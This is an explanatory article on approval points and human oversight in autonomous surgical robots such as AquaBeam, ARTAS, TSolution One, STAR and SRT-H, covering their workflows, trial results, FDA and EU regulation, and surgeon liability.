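HYDROS changes who can approve treatment and what they approve. With AquaBeam, the physician authorises treatment by pressing a "+" button on the motor unit. HYDROS has separate screens for the surgeon and support staff, and according to the FDA it accepts authorisation only on the surgeon's screen. An optional AI feature places four landmarks, which the surgeon can then move. In the cross-section view, the surgeon can no longer rotate the protected zone around the verumontanum.

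### Harvesting hair

ARTAS takes hair follicles from the back of the scalp so that a doctor can transplant them to bald areas. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *THE ARTAS SYSTEM FROM RESTORATION ROBOTICS* (2011), the physician positions the robot over the scalp. The robot then identifies each follicle, cuts it free with a needle and sucks it into a container.

A frame called a tensioner keeps the skin taut and carries markers that the robot's cameras can follow. According to Innolitics (2013), the robot highlights the follicles it will harvest, tracks its progress and uses the markers to adjust its direction. The physician can therefore see the next targets, but the summaries do not mention a separate confirmation for each follicle. Confirming each one would hardly be practical, since a transplant can need more than a thousand.

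A later version also makes the small cuts that receive the transplanted hair. According to Innolitics (2013), the operator sets the density, depth and angle of the cuts and either picks the sites by hand or lets the software pick them. So the physician approves the pattern of cuts, and the robot makes them.

The 2011 summary lists a safety subsystem but does not explain how the physician stops the needle. Stopping should be easier than in knee surgery, because each follicle has its own small cut and an interruption leaves at most one unfinished. The robot can then use the markers to find its place again, and a physician who dislikes the results can change the settings for the remaining follicles.

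### Drilling for a dental implant

An implant robot drills a hole in the jaw and screws in an artificial tooth root. The dentist plans the implant's position on a scan of the jaw, then attaches a tracker to the patient's teeth or bone so that cameras can follow the jaw's movements. *Understanding the Workflows* lists four checks to make before drilling. The tracker must be stable, known landmarks must match the scan, nothing may block the cameras' view, and the dentist must be able to see the display comfortably.

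With the most autonomous robots, the dentist also teaches the path into and out of the mouth by dragging the drill along it by hand. The robot records the path and repeats it. This is a neat way to approve the path, because the dentist physically tries it instead of judging it on a screen. It doesn't cover the drilling, which follows the plan.

The robot then drills and places the implant by itself while the dentist watches and can intervene with a foot pedal or buttons. The white paper does not set out a procedure for resuming, but it warns that even a small displacement of the tracker during the operation can make the system inaccurate. A dentist who has stopped because the patient moved therefore has good reason to check the landmarks again before letting the drill continue.

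Engineers from the manufacturer often attend these operations, and Liow and colleagues needed one of its staff in the room to control TSolution One. So the supervising surgeon is not always the only person supervising, or the one who understands the machine best.

### Why one approval can cover a whole plan

Approving a whole plan at once is reasonable if the surgeon can see in advance everything the robot will act on, and if none of it changes before the last cut. Bone comes close to meeting both conditions because it shows up clearly on a CT scan and keeps the same shape between the scan and the operation.

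Rigidity also makes registration simple. Six numbers describe where a rigid object is, three for its position and three for the direction it faces. The robot can work out all six, and so locate the whole bone, from three landmarks that do not lie on one line. *Understanding the Workflows* also gives three as the minimum for this kind of registration. Three points on a bowel or gallbladder would reveal little about the rest of the organ, which can stretch and fold between them. The FDA's clearance for TSolution One accordingly limits it to procedures in which the surgeon can refer to rigid anatomical structures.

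The prostate is soft, so AquaBeam has to compensate in other ways. Arms fixed to the operating table hold the handpiece and the ultrasound probe. Zorn recommends a general anaesthetic with a muscle relaxant to keep the patient completely still. The surgeon approves the plan on live images shortly before the cut, so the tissue has little time to change. ARTAS relies even less on a plan made in advance, because it images the skin again as it works.

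None of this would help much with a gallbladder, because the surgeon finds the cystic duct only by dissecting. A plan approved before the operation would have to specify a cut through a structure nobody had seen yet.

Even with bone, the robot will carry out the approved plan correctly only if the registration is accurate. If the registration is off by three millimetres, the robot will carry out a good plan three millimetres from where it should. The surgeon can't catch this error when approving the plan, because it doesn't exist yet. Checking that the real knee matches the scanned one is therefore a separate approval point, and arguably a more important one than approving the plan.

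### What American regulators require

A company that wants to sell a surgical robot in the United States can take one of three routes through the FDA. The usual one is the 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Forty-four of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' count took this route. The other five used the De Novo route, which is for devices without a predicate. As the FDA (2018) explains in its order on waterjet systems, the law automatically puts a new kind of device into Class III, the highest risk class, regardless of how risky it is. In a De Novo request, the company asks the FDA to move the device to a lower class. The third route, premarket approval, is the strictest, and no robot in the count used it.

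Equivalence can be a loose standard. One of the two predicates for ARTAS, which harvests hair, was Robodoc. AquaBeam, which entered by the De Novo route, later served as the predicate for HYDROS, with its AI landmarks. Lee and colleagues worry about "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each equivalent to the last, adds up to a much more complex machine whose maker never had to prove it as a new device.

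The FDA does not assign robots a level of autonomy. It treats all surgical robots as Class II, or moderate risk, and prefers to describe them in a way that implies a surgeon is in direct and continuous control. TSolution One's clearance describes the robot as working "under the direction of the surgeon", which is broad enough to include a surgeon who only starts the robot and watches it.

The rules for waterjet systems are more specific. eCFR's *Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal* is the regulation that resulted from AquaBeam's clearance. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017), the regulation contains eleven special controls, including one that requires physicians to learn how to override or stop the cut. None of them requires the robot to wait for approval before cutting. AquaBeam and HYDROS wait because their manufacturer designed them that way and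 the FDA cleared that design.

The makers of some of these robots also had to show results in patients. In AquaBeam's trial, 181 men had either the waterjet or the standard operation. By three months, 25% of the waterjet group had had one of the complications the trial counted, compared with 40% of the standard group. The difference was mainly because fewer men in the waterjet group had problems with ejaculation. TSolution One's trial had 115 patients and no control group. The leg ended up misaligned in 13% of them, compared with 32% in earlier reports of manual surgery. These trials tested robot and surgeon together, so they cannot show how many errors, if any, the surgeons caught when they approved the plans.

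### What European regulators require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also sorts devices by risk, and an independent certifier, called a notified body, must assess all but the simplest. One of its classification rules comes close to regulating autonomy. A treatment device goes into the highest class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how it manages the patient. The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. A robot that identified diseased tissue and decided by itself what to remove could fall under this rule, but one that only suggested to a surgeon what to remove might not.

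The AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of human oversight. It counts AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough.

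Article 14 requires a way to stop a surgical robot, but not consent before it acts, so the requirement is closer to a veto than to an approval point. The Act is stricter about approval in remote face recognition. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 may not apply to some robots. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. TSolution One follows a predetermined control file, so it may not count as AI, but the landmark feature in HYDROS probably would.

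Article 14 does not yet bind manufacturers of surgical robots. Under the Act as passed, it applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, to August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply directly.

### Who answers for an approved step?

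If a surgeon approves a plan and the robot harms the patient while carrying it out, the usual view is that the surgeon is responsible. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes that despite changes in operating-room teams, the surgeon, or sometimes the anaesthetist, still has ultimate responsibility for the patient's safety. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, likewise said in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain accountable for the harm that results.

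It makes sense to require the surgeon's approval, because the surgeon has examined the patient, knows what the operation is meant to achieve and can refuse to start the robot. Approval also makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision, which gives that person a strong reason to look carefully. Without it, each party could blame another. *Evolving surgical teams* warns of this kind of confusion, in which decisions come from an AI model and nobody is sure who is in charge.

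The objection is that approval can put the blame on someone who had no way of knowing better. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology. Lee and colleagues object more mildly that making the surgeon the final decision-maker may be adequate for today's robots, but they think it is not adequate for more autonomous ones.

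The objection is fairer for some errors than for others. A surgeon using TSolution One for a knee operation can see during planning that an implant is too large, and during milling that a ligament is in the cutter's path, so it makes sense to hold the surgeon responsible for those errors. But a fault in the file that controls the arm doesn't appear on the planning screen, so the surgeon can't catch it by reviewing the plan. Registration errors are in between, because the surgeon can detect them only if the system offers a good way to check.

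The law already makes this distinction in principle. A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon took less care than a competent colleague would have, so approving a plan with a hidden fault is not negligent in itself. But the patient may then have nobody to hold liable, because proving that the robot was defective is difficult and expensive. In 2009 a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the claim of Roland Mracek, whose surgeon had to finish a prostate operation without the da Vinci robot after it displayed error messages, because Mracek had no expert witness to show that the robot was defective or had caused his injuries.

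Other courts have considered whether people were warned of the risks. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient in that case had nerve damage after a hip replacement with Robodoc, but still lost because the doctors had warned of nerve damage. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that the manufacturer of the da Vinci had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon, about its dangers. None of these three cases was decided on whether a surgeon should have approved a particular step.

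In the United States, the regulatory route also affects whom a patient can sue. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed patients to bring state-law claims over a device with 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most such claims over devices with premarket approval. If Level 4 robots have to go through premarket approval, as some expect, patients could find it harder to sue either the surgeon or the manufacturer. No surgeon would have approved the robot's decision, and the manufacturer would have much stronger legal protection than it has today.

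By contrast, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one. This would help a patient whose surgeon approved a sound plan that the robot then carried out badly. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the robots already in hospitals remain under the old rules.

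## How does STAR divide a suturing operation between surgeon and robot?

STAR, the research robot that sews bowel, plans during the operation because bowel slides, stretches and moves with every breath. A plan that fits before the first stitch may no longer fit by the tenth. In knee milling, a surgeon can approve a single plan because bone keeps its shape, but STAR's developers had to decide when a person should approve a new one.

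The task is an anastomosis, which means sewing together two open ends of a tube in the body, such as the bowel after a surgeon has removed a diseased piece. The stitches have to be even and close together, or the bowel leaks. Peter Kim, a surgeon on the first STAR team, said in Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* that a significant leak raises the risk of dying three to tenfold.

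STAR sews with a motorised version of a commercial keyhole instrument, which drives a curved needle round a fixed circular path. In EEDesignIt's *STAR*, Simon Leonard, a computer scientist on the project, compares it to a nail gun because the team only has to aim and shoot. The needle takes half a second to go through the tissue, according to *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022). That is too short for anyone to spot a badly aimed stitch and stop it, so any objection has to come before the robot drives the needle.

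### Sewing step by step in 2016

A team at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, tested the first version of STAR in open surgery on pigs. They held the bowel still outside the animal's body and placed markers on it that glow under near-infrared light. The robot followed the markers with one camera and measured the shape of the tissue with another. It then planned a single line of stitches and placed them while an operator monitored every sub-step.

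Saeidi and colleagues later reported that the robot placed 57.8% of the stitches without any adjustment. News reports gave similar percentages for different measures. Strickland wrote in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that people helped in about 40% of the trials, while Scientific American wrote that the robot worked autonomously for 60% of the experiment. These measures are not equivalent, since a robot could place most of its stitches alone and still need help in every operation.

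Kim said the robot could have managed without the help. He told reporters that "we were like parents with a young child that was about to walk". If he was right, the 57.8% partly reflects how nervous the supervisors were. Any figure for how much a robot does unaided depends partly on its supervisors, because cautious ones step in early and lower it.

In its announcement, *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, the hospital Children's National reported that all four live pigs survived without complications. The robot spaced its stitches more evenly than experienced surgeons did, and its seams withstood higher pressure before leaking. But its fastest operation on a live pig took 35 minutes, while a surgeon sewing by hand took eight. The hospital pointed out that keyhole anastomosis in patients takes 30 to 90 minutes, but that comparison favors the robot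 because it was doing open surgery, which is easier.

Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, told Strickland that the task did not justify such elaborate equipment, because surgeons often join bowel in seconds with staplers. He also noted that people had placed the markers the robot relied on. The team presented the work as a proof of concept, though Kim hoped that some of the technology could reach patients within two years. Well after that period, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review of robots for chest operations, still describes STAR as preclinical, and as the most advanced example of its kind.

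### Choosing between two plans

The 2022 version of STAR works through keyhole ports, which makes the task harder. The bowel stays inside the abdomen and moves as the animal breathes. A surgeon first cuts the bowel, lines up the two ends and hangs them from threads that run through the abdominal wall. The team then puts the glowing markers on the corners of the tissue. One robot arm holds the suturing tool and another holds the camera.

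The sewing then goes as follows:

1. The operator starts the planning from a screen. A neural network tracks the markers and detects when the bowel is still between breaths.
2. The camera system projects a pattern of light onto the bowel and reconstructs its three-dimensional shape.
3. The software draws two candidate plans, filters out noise and checks whether the tool would collide with the tissue.
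4. The operator chooses and approves one of the plans.
5. The robot moves to the first planned point and places a stitch. It waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, then pulls the stitch tight.
6. The camera takes another image. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, the robot notifies the operator, who starts a new round of planning and approves the result. Otherwise the robot suggests keeping the plan and goes on to the next stitch.

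Both plans space the stitches 3 mm apart, but one adds stitches at the corners, where the geometry makes a leak-free seam difficult. The software has already set the spacing and the position of every stitch, so the operator decides only whether the corners need more.

The collision check leaves more to the operator. The software overlays the tool's shape on its model of the bowel, then counts the points the tool would hit and the points that would fit correctly inside the tool's jaw. If the first count is more than 80% of the second, the software warns that the stitch may go wrong, and the operator can ask for another plan.

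The operator supervises on a flat image, although the robot works from a three-dimensional one. Saeidi and colleagues considered a flat image sufficient because the robot does the measuring and planning. It is probably good enough for choosing between two plans, but may be less good for judging whether both layers of bowel are inside the jaw, because that depends partly on depth.

The robot also times each stitch to the animal's breathing. The bowel stays still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of each breath, so a half-second needle movement fits into the pause. At 14 breaths a minute, the rate the team simulated in the laboratory, another pause comes about four seconds later. If the operator needs more time to decide, the robot can use the next pause.

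### When the robot asks again

After each stitch, the software compares the position of every marker with its position when sewing began under the current plan. It recommends a new plan if, for any marker,

‖*x*ₖ − *x*₀‖ > 3 mm

where *x*₀ is the marker's starting position and *x*ₖ is its position after stitch number *k*. The two bars on each side mean the straight-line distance between the two positions.

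The robot compares each image with the tissue's position at the start of the plan, so small movements add up. If the bowel shifts by 1 mm in the same direction with each stitch, the robot prompts the operator for a new plan after the fourth. This is a sensible way to decide when an approval has expired, because the operator approved the plan for bowel in a particular position. If the robot compared each image only with the previous one, the tissue could drift far from that position without triggering a prompt.

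The limit is 3 mm because a larger movement would exceed half the width of the tool's jaw, and the robot would misplace the next stitch if it kept to the old plan. But 3 mm is also the planned distance between stitches, so a movement just under the limit could misplace the next stitch by almost that full distance. The markers are also only at the corners, so the middle of a seam could bulge without moving them.

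The rule also can't detect a bad stitch. If the needle catches only one of the two layers of bowel, every marker may still be in the right place. The operator had to detect bad stitches and, when one occurred, interrupt the robot, shift the tool slightly using the on-screen controls and have the robot repeat the stitch.

In the 2022 workflow, the operator approves a plan and any later replacement. Between approvals, the robot keeps sewing unless the operator stops it. In 2016, the operator had to monitor every sub-step.

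### The test on artificial bowel

Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel. Each surgeon sewed one sample with ordinary keyhole instruments and one with a da Vinci, in random order. STAR sewed five samples. The samples moved up and down by 3 mm to imitate breathing. The team also deformed each sample three times during sewing by loosening and tightening the threads that held it.

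| | STAR | Keyhole by hand | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average spacing (mm) | 3.05 | 2.28 | 1.58 |
| Variation in spacing | 26.36% | 45.37% | 41.42% |
| Variation in stitch depth | 29.99% | 54.41% | 32.57% |
| Average time (minutes) | 55.41 | 51.08 | 31.96 |

The variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it adjusts for the surgeons' choice to place stitches closer together. STAR's spacing was clearly the most even. Its stitch depth, the distance from the edge of the bowel to the stitch, was more even than with hand instruments, but the difference from the da Vinci was not statistically significant. The surgeons were told to sew as they would in a patient, while STAR had a target of 3 mm and averaged almost exactly that. Some of the surgeons' unevenness may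 have been deliberate, for example if they put stitches closer together where they expected a leak.

STAR needed 20 corrections in 118 stitches, so the study reports that it placed 83.05% of them correctly at the first attempt. The true share would be slightly higher if any stitch needed two corrections. Twelve of the 20 corrections were at corners, and the operator moved the tool 3.1 mm on average.

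STAR's corrections are harder to compare with the surgeons'. The study counted a correction by a surgeon each time the needle went into the tissue and came straight out again. It counted STAR's corrections to the needle's placement, some of which may have happened before the needle touched the bowel. The table may therefore overstate how much damage the robot avoided.

Justin Opfermann, one of STAR's designers, said in Knowable Magazine's *Handing the surgeon's scalpel to a robot* that the robot's remaining errors came mostly from trouble finding the right angle at certain corners, and that success rates in newer trials were in the high 90s. He suggested that in future a person might only need to approve the plan and then watch.

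### More approval in live pigs

When the team moved from artificial bowel to live pigs, however, they added approval points. The operator had to adjust the robot's position before the first stitch and approve firing the needle. The team also used fewer plan options and replanning steps, and slowed the robot down. Saeidi and colleagues explain that they wanted to keep the procedure safe and comply with animal care rules, whereas artificial tissue had let them take more risks.

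With live bowel, the operator had less choice of plans than with artificial bowel but could refuse a puncture just before the needle went in, which the artificial bowel setup did not allow. That is a reasonable exchange, because the operator can correct a poor choice of plan before the needle goes in, while a puncture leaves a hole. It also shows that designers can vary the approval points on one robot according to what is at stake, without changing its level of autonomy.

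The robot sewed the bowel of four pigs. For comparison, a surgeon did the same operation on a fifth with ordinary keyhole instruments. After a week, the team removed the joined section of bowel and raised the pressure inside it until it leaked or reached 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi). They stopped there to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope, so a result of 1.2 psi means the seam held at the highest pressure they tried.

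| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Leak pressure (psi) | Sewing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 0.23 | 59.71 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 0.12 | 55.64 |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 1.2 | 65.73 |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 1.2 | 67.03 |
| Surgeon | 21 | 9 | 1.2 | 25.6 |

According to the study, STAR placed 66.28% of its 86 stitches in live animals correctly at the first attempt, well below its 83.05% on artificial bowel. The surgeon placed 57.14% of 21 stitches correctly at the first attempt. The live animals presented problems that were absent from the laboratory test. Swollen tissue sometimes did not fit into the jaw, gas leaked from the abdomen, and the tool bent where it passed through the port. The average correction grew to 3.85 mm, and the largest was 8.15 mm.

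The leak pressures are the weakest result. Two of the robot's four seams held at the maximum pressure, but the other two leaked at about a fifth and a tenth of it. Saeidi and colleagues report an average of 0.69 psi and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free seams. That conclusion is generous, because the surgeon's seam withstood far more pressure than the robot's two weaker ones. However, both pigs with the weaker seams gained weight during the week, and the team saw no difference under the microscope in how the robot's and the surgeon's seams healed.

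Of the four pigs, the one with the fewest corrections had one of the weak seams, and the one with the most had one of the strong seams. Four animals are far too few to establish a pattern, but the share of stitches a robot places unaided is clearly a poor substitute for testing the seam.

It is also unclear how much the approval before firing helped, because the study doesn't separate corrections made before the needle fired from those made afterwards. A correction could mean that the approval step worked, with only a delay, because the operator saw that the bowel was not properly inside the jaw and moved the tool, or that it failed, because the operator approved firing and the needle then missed.

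### What supervision costs in time

On artificial bowel, replanning and supervision added 19.66 minutes per sample, about 35% of the total time. With an average of 23.6 stitches per sample, that is about 50 seconds a stitch:

19.66 × 60 ÷ 23.6 ≈ 50

The fifty seconds per stitch spent on planning and supervision is an upper limit on how long approval took, and the real figure was probably much lower. Planning included moving the camera closer to the bowel, calculating and saving the plans, and moving the camera back to a safe distance. Supervision included correcting the tool's position as well as approving plans. The team had also deformed every sample on purpose, which made more replanning necessary.

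STAR took about 23 minutes longer per sample than surgeons using the da Vinci, mostly because of replanning and supervision. Surgeons using the da Vinci also have to plan and check each stitch, but they do it while their hands are moving, so nobody times it separately. Part of the time counted as supervising STAR is therefore spent on thinking that a teleoperated robot also requires.

In the pigs, planning took an average of 8.5 minutes for three plans, and supervision took another 10.2 minutes. Together they took up 18.7 of the 62 minutes of sewing, or about 52 seconds a stitch. This is almost the same as on artificial bowel, even though the operator now had to approve the needle as well, probably because the team replanned less.

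The study does not give a separate time for approving the needle. Supervision in the pigs averaged about 28 seconds a stitch, including corrections. If that figure covers the approvals and the operator approved every stitch, each approval took less than 28 seconds on average. The whole procedure, including preparation, lasted about four hours, and the 10.2 minutes of supervision made up about 4% of it.

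Even without the time spent on planning and supervision, STAR would have needed about 43 minutes for the sewing, compared with the surgeon's 25.6. Much of the remaining difference came from the team limiting the robot's speed so that the tool would not press too hard on the ports or hit tissue as the animal breathed. Saeidi and colleagues expect better sensors to allow higher speeds, quicker planning and fewer corrections.

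These times show how long supervision took, but not whether it was worth the time. The team compared the robot with surgeons, but testing the value of supervision would have required running the same robot under different approval schemes, for example with and without approval before each needle fires, and comparing the seams. They also did not report how often the operator rejected a plan or refused to let the needle fire. The approvals may have prevented a good deal of damage if this happened often, or achieved little if it never happened.

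Comparing the 2016 and 2022 robots also doesn't show whether less supervision does harm. The share of stitches that needed no adjustment rose from 57.8% to 83.05% while the operator had fewer steps to monitor, but the team had also improved the tissue tracking, planning, collision checks and camera control. In live pigs, where the team added approval points, the 2022 figure was only 66.28%.

The live-animal comparison with a surgeon is also weak because it rests on one operation on one pig. An unusually fast or slow surgeon could have changed the time difference considerably. The team used few animals for ethical reasons, and they could not use a da Vinci because the hospital reserved its machine for human patients.

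### Asking only when a stitch has failed

The STAR researchers have since tried to automate some of the operator's work with better sensing. Saeidi and colleagues planned a sensor at the tip of the tool to check whether both layers of bowel were in the jaw before the needle fired. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for a different suturing task, closing the top of the vagina after the womb is removed. The system tracks the tissue without markers and plans the stitches to minimize collisions between the tool and the tissue.

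A smaller robot from the same group, µSTAR, sews blood vessels and can detect some of its mistakes. Haworth, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis*, tested it on pig arteries about 5 mm wide, outside the body. A user loads the two ends of the artery into a holder, which turns them so that the robot can place eight stitches around the join. For each side of a stitch, the robot takes a picture, finds the edge of the vessel with a light-based depth sensor, fires the needle and takes another picture. A neural network compares the two. If its output indicates that the needle missed, the robot prompts the user to decide whether to try again.

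Haworth and colleagues say that µSTAR corrects missed stitches autonomously, but in their workflow the user decides whether to retry after a miss. The user therefore doesn't have to approve every stitch, and the arrangement suits this kind of mistake because a needle that misses the vessel has usually done little damage. It would be useless for scissors, because the user would be consulted only after the robot had cut the wrong duct.

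µSTAR also asks only if the network notices the mistake. The network judged 87.04% of its test pairs correctly, or 47 out of 54. When it takes a missed stitch for a good one, the user gets no question and has to spot the gap unprompted. The robot has a separate rule for when it can't find the edge of the vessel. It scans up to three times, and if all three fail, the user has to position it by hand.

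µSTAR placed 90% of its stitches without human intervention, but the user still pulled the thread through and cut it after each one, and a graduate student tied the knots at the end. In leak tests, the robot's seams did not differ significantly from those of three surgeons. It took 353 seconds a stitch, including the knots, while the surgeons averaged 141. Most of the robot's time went on scanning for the edge of the vessel and moving between points.

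## Can a robot trained on demonstrations run a surgical step without asking?

STAR's software measures the bowel and calculates the stitches in advance, so it always has a plan to show the surgeon. Some newer surgical robots have no such plan and instead run on a policy, a program that turns camera images into robot movements. The policy is trained on recordings of people doing the task, which is called imitation learning. It typically works out only the next second or two of movement, so it is less obvious what a surgeon could approve, or when.

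The best-known example is SRT-H, developed at Johns Hopkins University by the group of Axel Krieger, who also worked on STAR. It controls a research version of the da Vinci and carries out two steps of a gallbladder removal, closing the cystic duct and artery with clips and cutting them.

### Instructions in words

SRT-H consists of two policies. The high-level policy watches the video from the camera that shows the operation and decides what should happen next. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it takes the five latest images every three seconds and produces three things:

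- a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera
- a correction flag, which is either true or false

The low-level policy moves the arms. It receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false, along with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments. From these it produces about two seconds of movement. For example, if the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, the high-level policy should set the flag to true and give a corrective instruction for which way to move. Once the applier is around one tube, the flag goes back to false and the clipping continues.

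Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can read them and override them by speaking. A designer could also make the robot wait for the surgeon to approve certain instructions, such as those to cut. In the experiments, SRT-H acted on its instructions without waiting for approval.

The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time, and picked the right one of 18 kinds of correction 70% of the time. It makes a decision every three seconds, so it sets the flag wrongly about once a minute. A wrong flag matters little while the robot is reaching for tissue, because a new instruction arrives three seconds later, but the robot can close a pair of scissors in that time.

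### Learning to cut from pretend cuts

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident teleoperated the robot on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body, recording about 18,000 demonstrations over about 20 hours in total. The team divided the work into 17 short tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts between them, then does the same on the right. It returns to a starting position after each clip and each cut.

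About 13,200 of the demonstrations show a task going well. In the other 5,200 or so, the assistant deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to recover. During training, the flag was false for the first kind and true for the second, which is how the policy learned when to switch.

Most of the cuts in the demonstrations were not real. To record many demonstrations on each gallbladder, the assistants used clips that did not latch and placed the scissors around a tube without fully closing them. They cut the tube only in the last repetition. With two tubes per gallbladder, the collection contains at most 68 real cuts. For the others, the team later edited the recorded movements so that the blades closed.

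This happens because cutting is irreversible. An assistant can grasp the same gallbladder a hundred times but can't practise cutting a duct that has already been cut. A robot that learns from demonstrations on real tissue therefore tends to have the least real experience of the actions that most need to be right. The recovery demonstrations all begin with a badly placed instrument, so they teach the robot how to avoid a bad cut but not what to do after one.

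People also did the part of the operation where surgeons most often go wrong. Before recording anything, they dissected each gallbladder until they reached the critical view of safety. They excluded about 10% of the specimens for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The remaining specimens always had two separate tubes, and the left one was usually the cystic duct. The policy learned to clip the left tube and then the right one, without having to identify whether either was the common bile duct. In Way and colleagues' series, nearly all the injuries began with misperceiving the anatomy, and very few with poor technical skill, which is the part SRT-H automates.

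### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The team then tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders it had not been trained on. *SRT-H* reports that the system succeeded on all eight without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. It also coped with changes to its starting position and with red dye added to imitate blood. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, it moved the instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly but was about 41% slower.

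The only help people gave was to fit a new clip or a different tool, and the robot paused whenever it needed one. One of these pauses came just before each cut, when someone replaced the clip applier with the scissors. A surgeon could have used that pause to look at the tube again, adding almost no time.

Self-correction is important in a long sequence because the chances of failure add up. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete the whole sequence only 60% of the time:

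0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60

A robot that completed each task 99% of the time would still fail on about one gallbladder in six. To find out which parts of SRT-H's design prevented such failures, the team tested four reduced versions. One had no corrective instructions, one had no cameras on the instruments, and one merged the two policies into one. The fourth skipped a late stage of training in which the high-level policy learns from corrections made while the robot is running. The team compared success, speed and recovery from mistakes, and concluded that splitting the work between two policies made the robot better at recovering.

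Eight successes in a row are impressive but give little information about rare errors. A robot with a 69% success rate would succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Surgeons injure a bile duct in about 3 of every 1,000 operations, and a robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

The tissue was also dead, so it did not bleed or move with breathing, and a wrong cut would have spoiled a specimen without harming anyone. This makes it reasonable to let a robot run without approval in a laboratory, but gives little support for doing so in a patient. Krieger's earlier team had made the same distinction with STAR, adding approval points when it moved from artificial bowel to live pigs.

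### Electric current in a live rabbit

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues in Seoul describe a policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits and divided the tissue by electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut or seal. As far as they know, no learned policy had switched on such current in a living animal before.

The team collected the demonstrations without the robot, by clipping small sensors onto ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments and recording a surgeon operating on four live rabbits. This gave 849 usable demonstrations totalling 135 minutes. Here too, most of the cuts were rehearsals, in which the surgeon pressed the pedal with the current off. The surgeon actually divided the appendix only once in each animal.

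The team then trained the policy and ran it on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments and checked whether their positions were within the range covered by the demonstrations. The surgeon then handed over control and used a key to indicate the current phase of the operation: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

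The current could flow only if five conditions held:

1. The policy's signal for the current was above a set threshold.
2. The policy had requested the current twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. An operator interlock permitted it.

An interlock is a condition that must be met before a dangerous function can be switched on. The first two conditions filter out brief flickers in the policy's output. The third reduces the risk of burning something beside the jaws. The last two keep the current off until the system is ready and a person allows it. The operator has more control if they have to hold the interlock throughout the burn, because letting go stops the current. Setting it once at the start is closer to plan approval.

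None of the five conditions tests whether the tissue in the jaws is the appendix. If the policy had grasped the wrong piece of bowel, closed the jaws and steadily requested current, the first three conditions would still have been met. Only a person who noticed and withheld the current or took back control could have protected the patient.

The team had also set error limits in advance for recorded operations that the policy had not trained on. The policy could request current at the wrong time in at most 5% of cases, and did so in 1.9%. It could fail to request current when needed in up to 30% of cases, and did so in 3.2%. The stricter limit on false requests makes sense because they may burn healthy tissue, whereas a missed request delays the cut.

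| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control (seconds) | 34.2 | 16.8 | 14.7 | – |
| Time with current on (seconds) | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |

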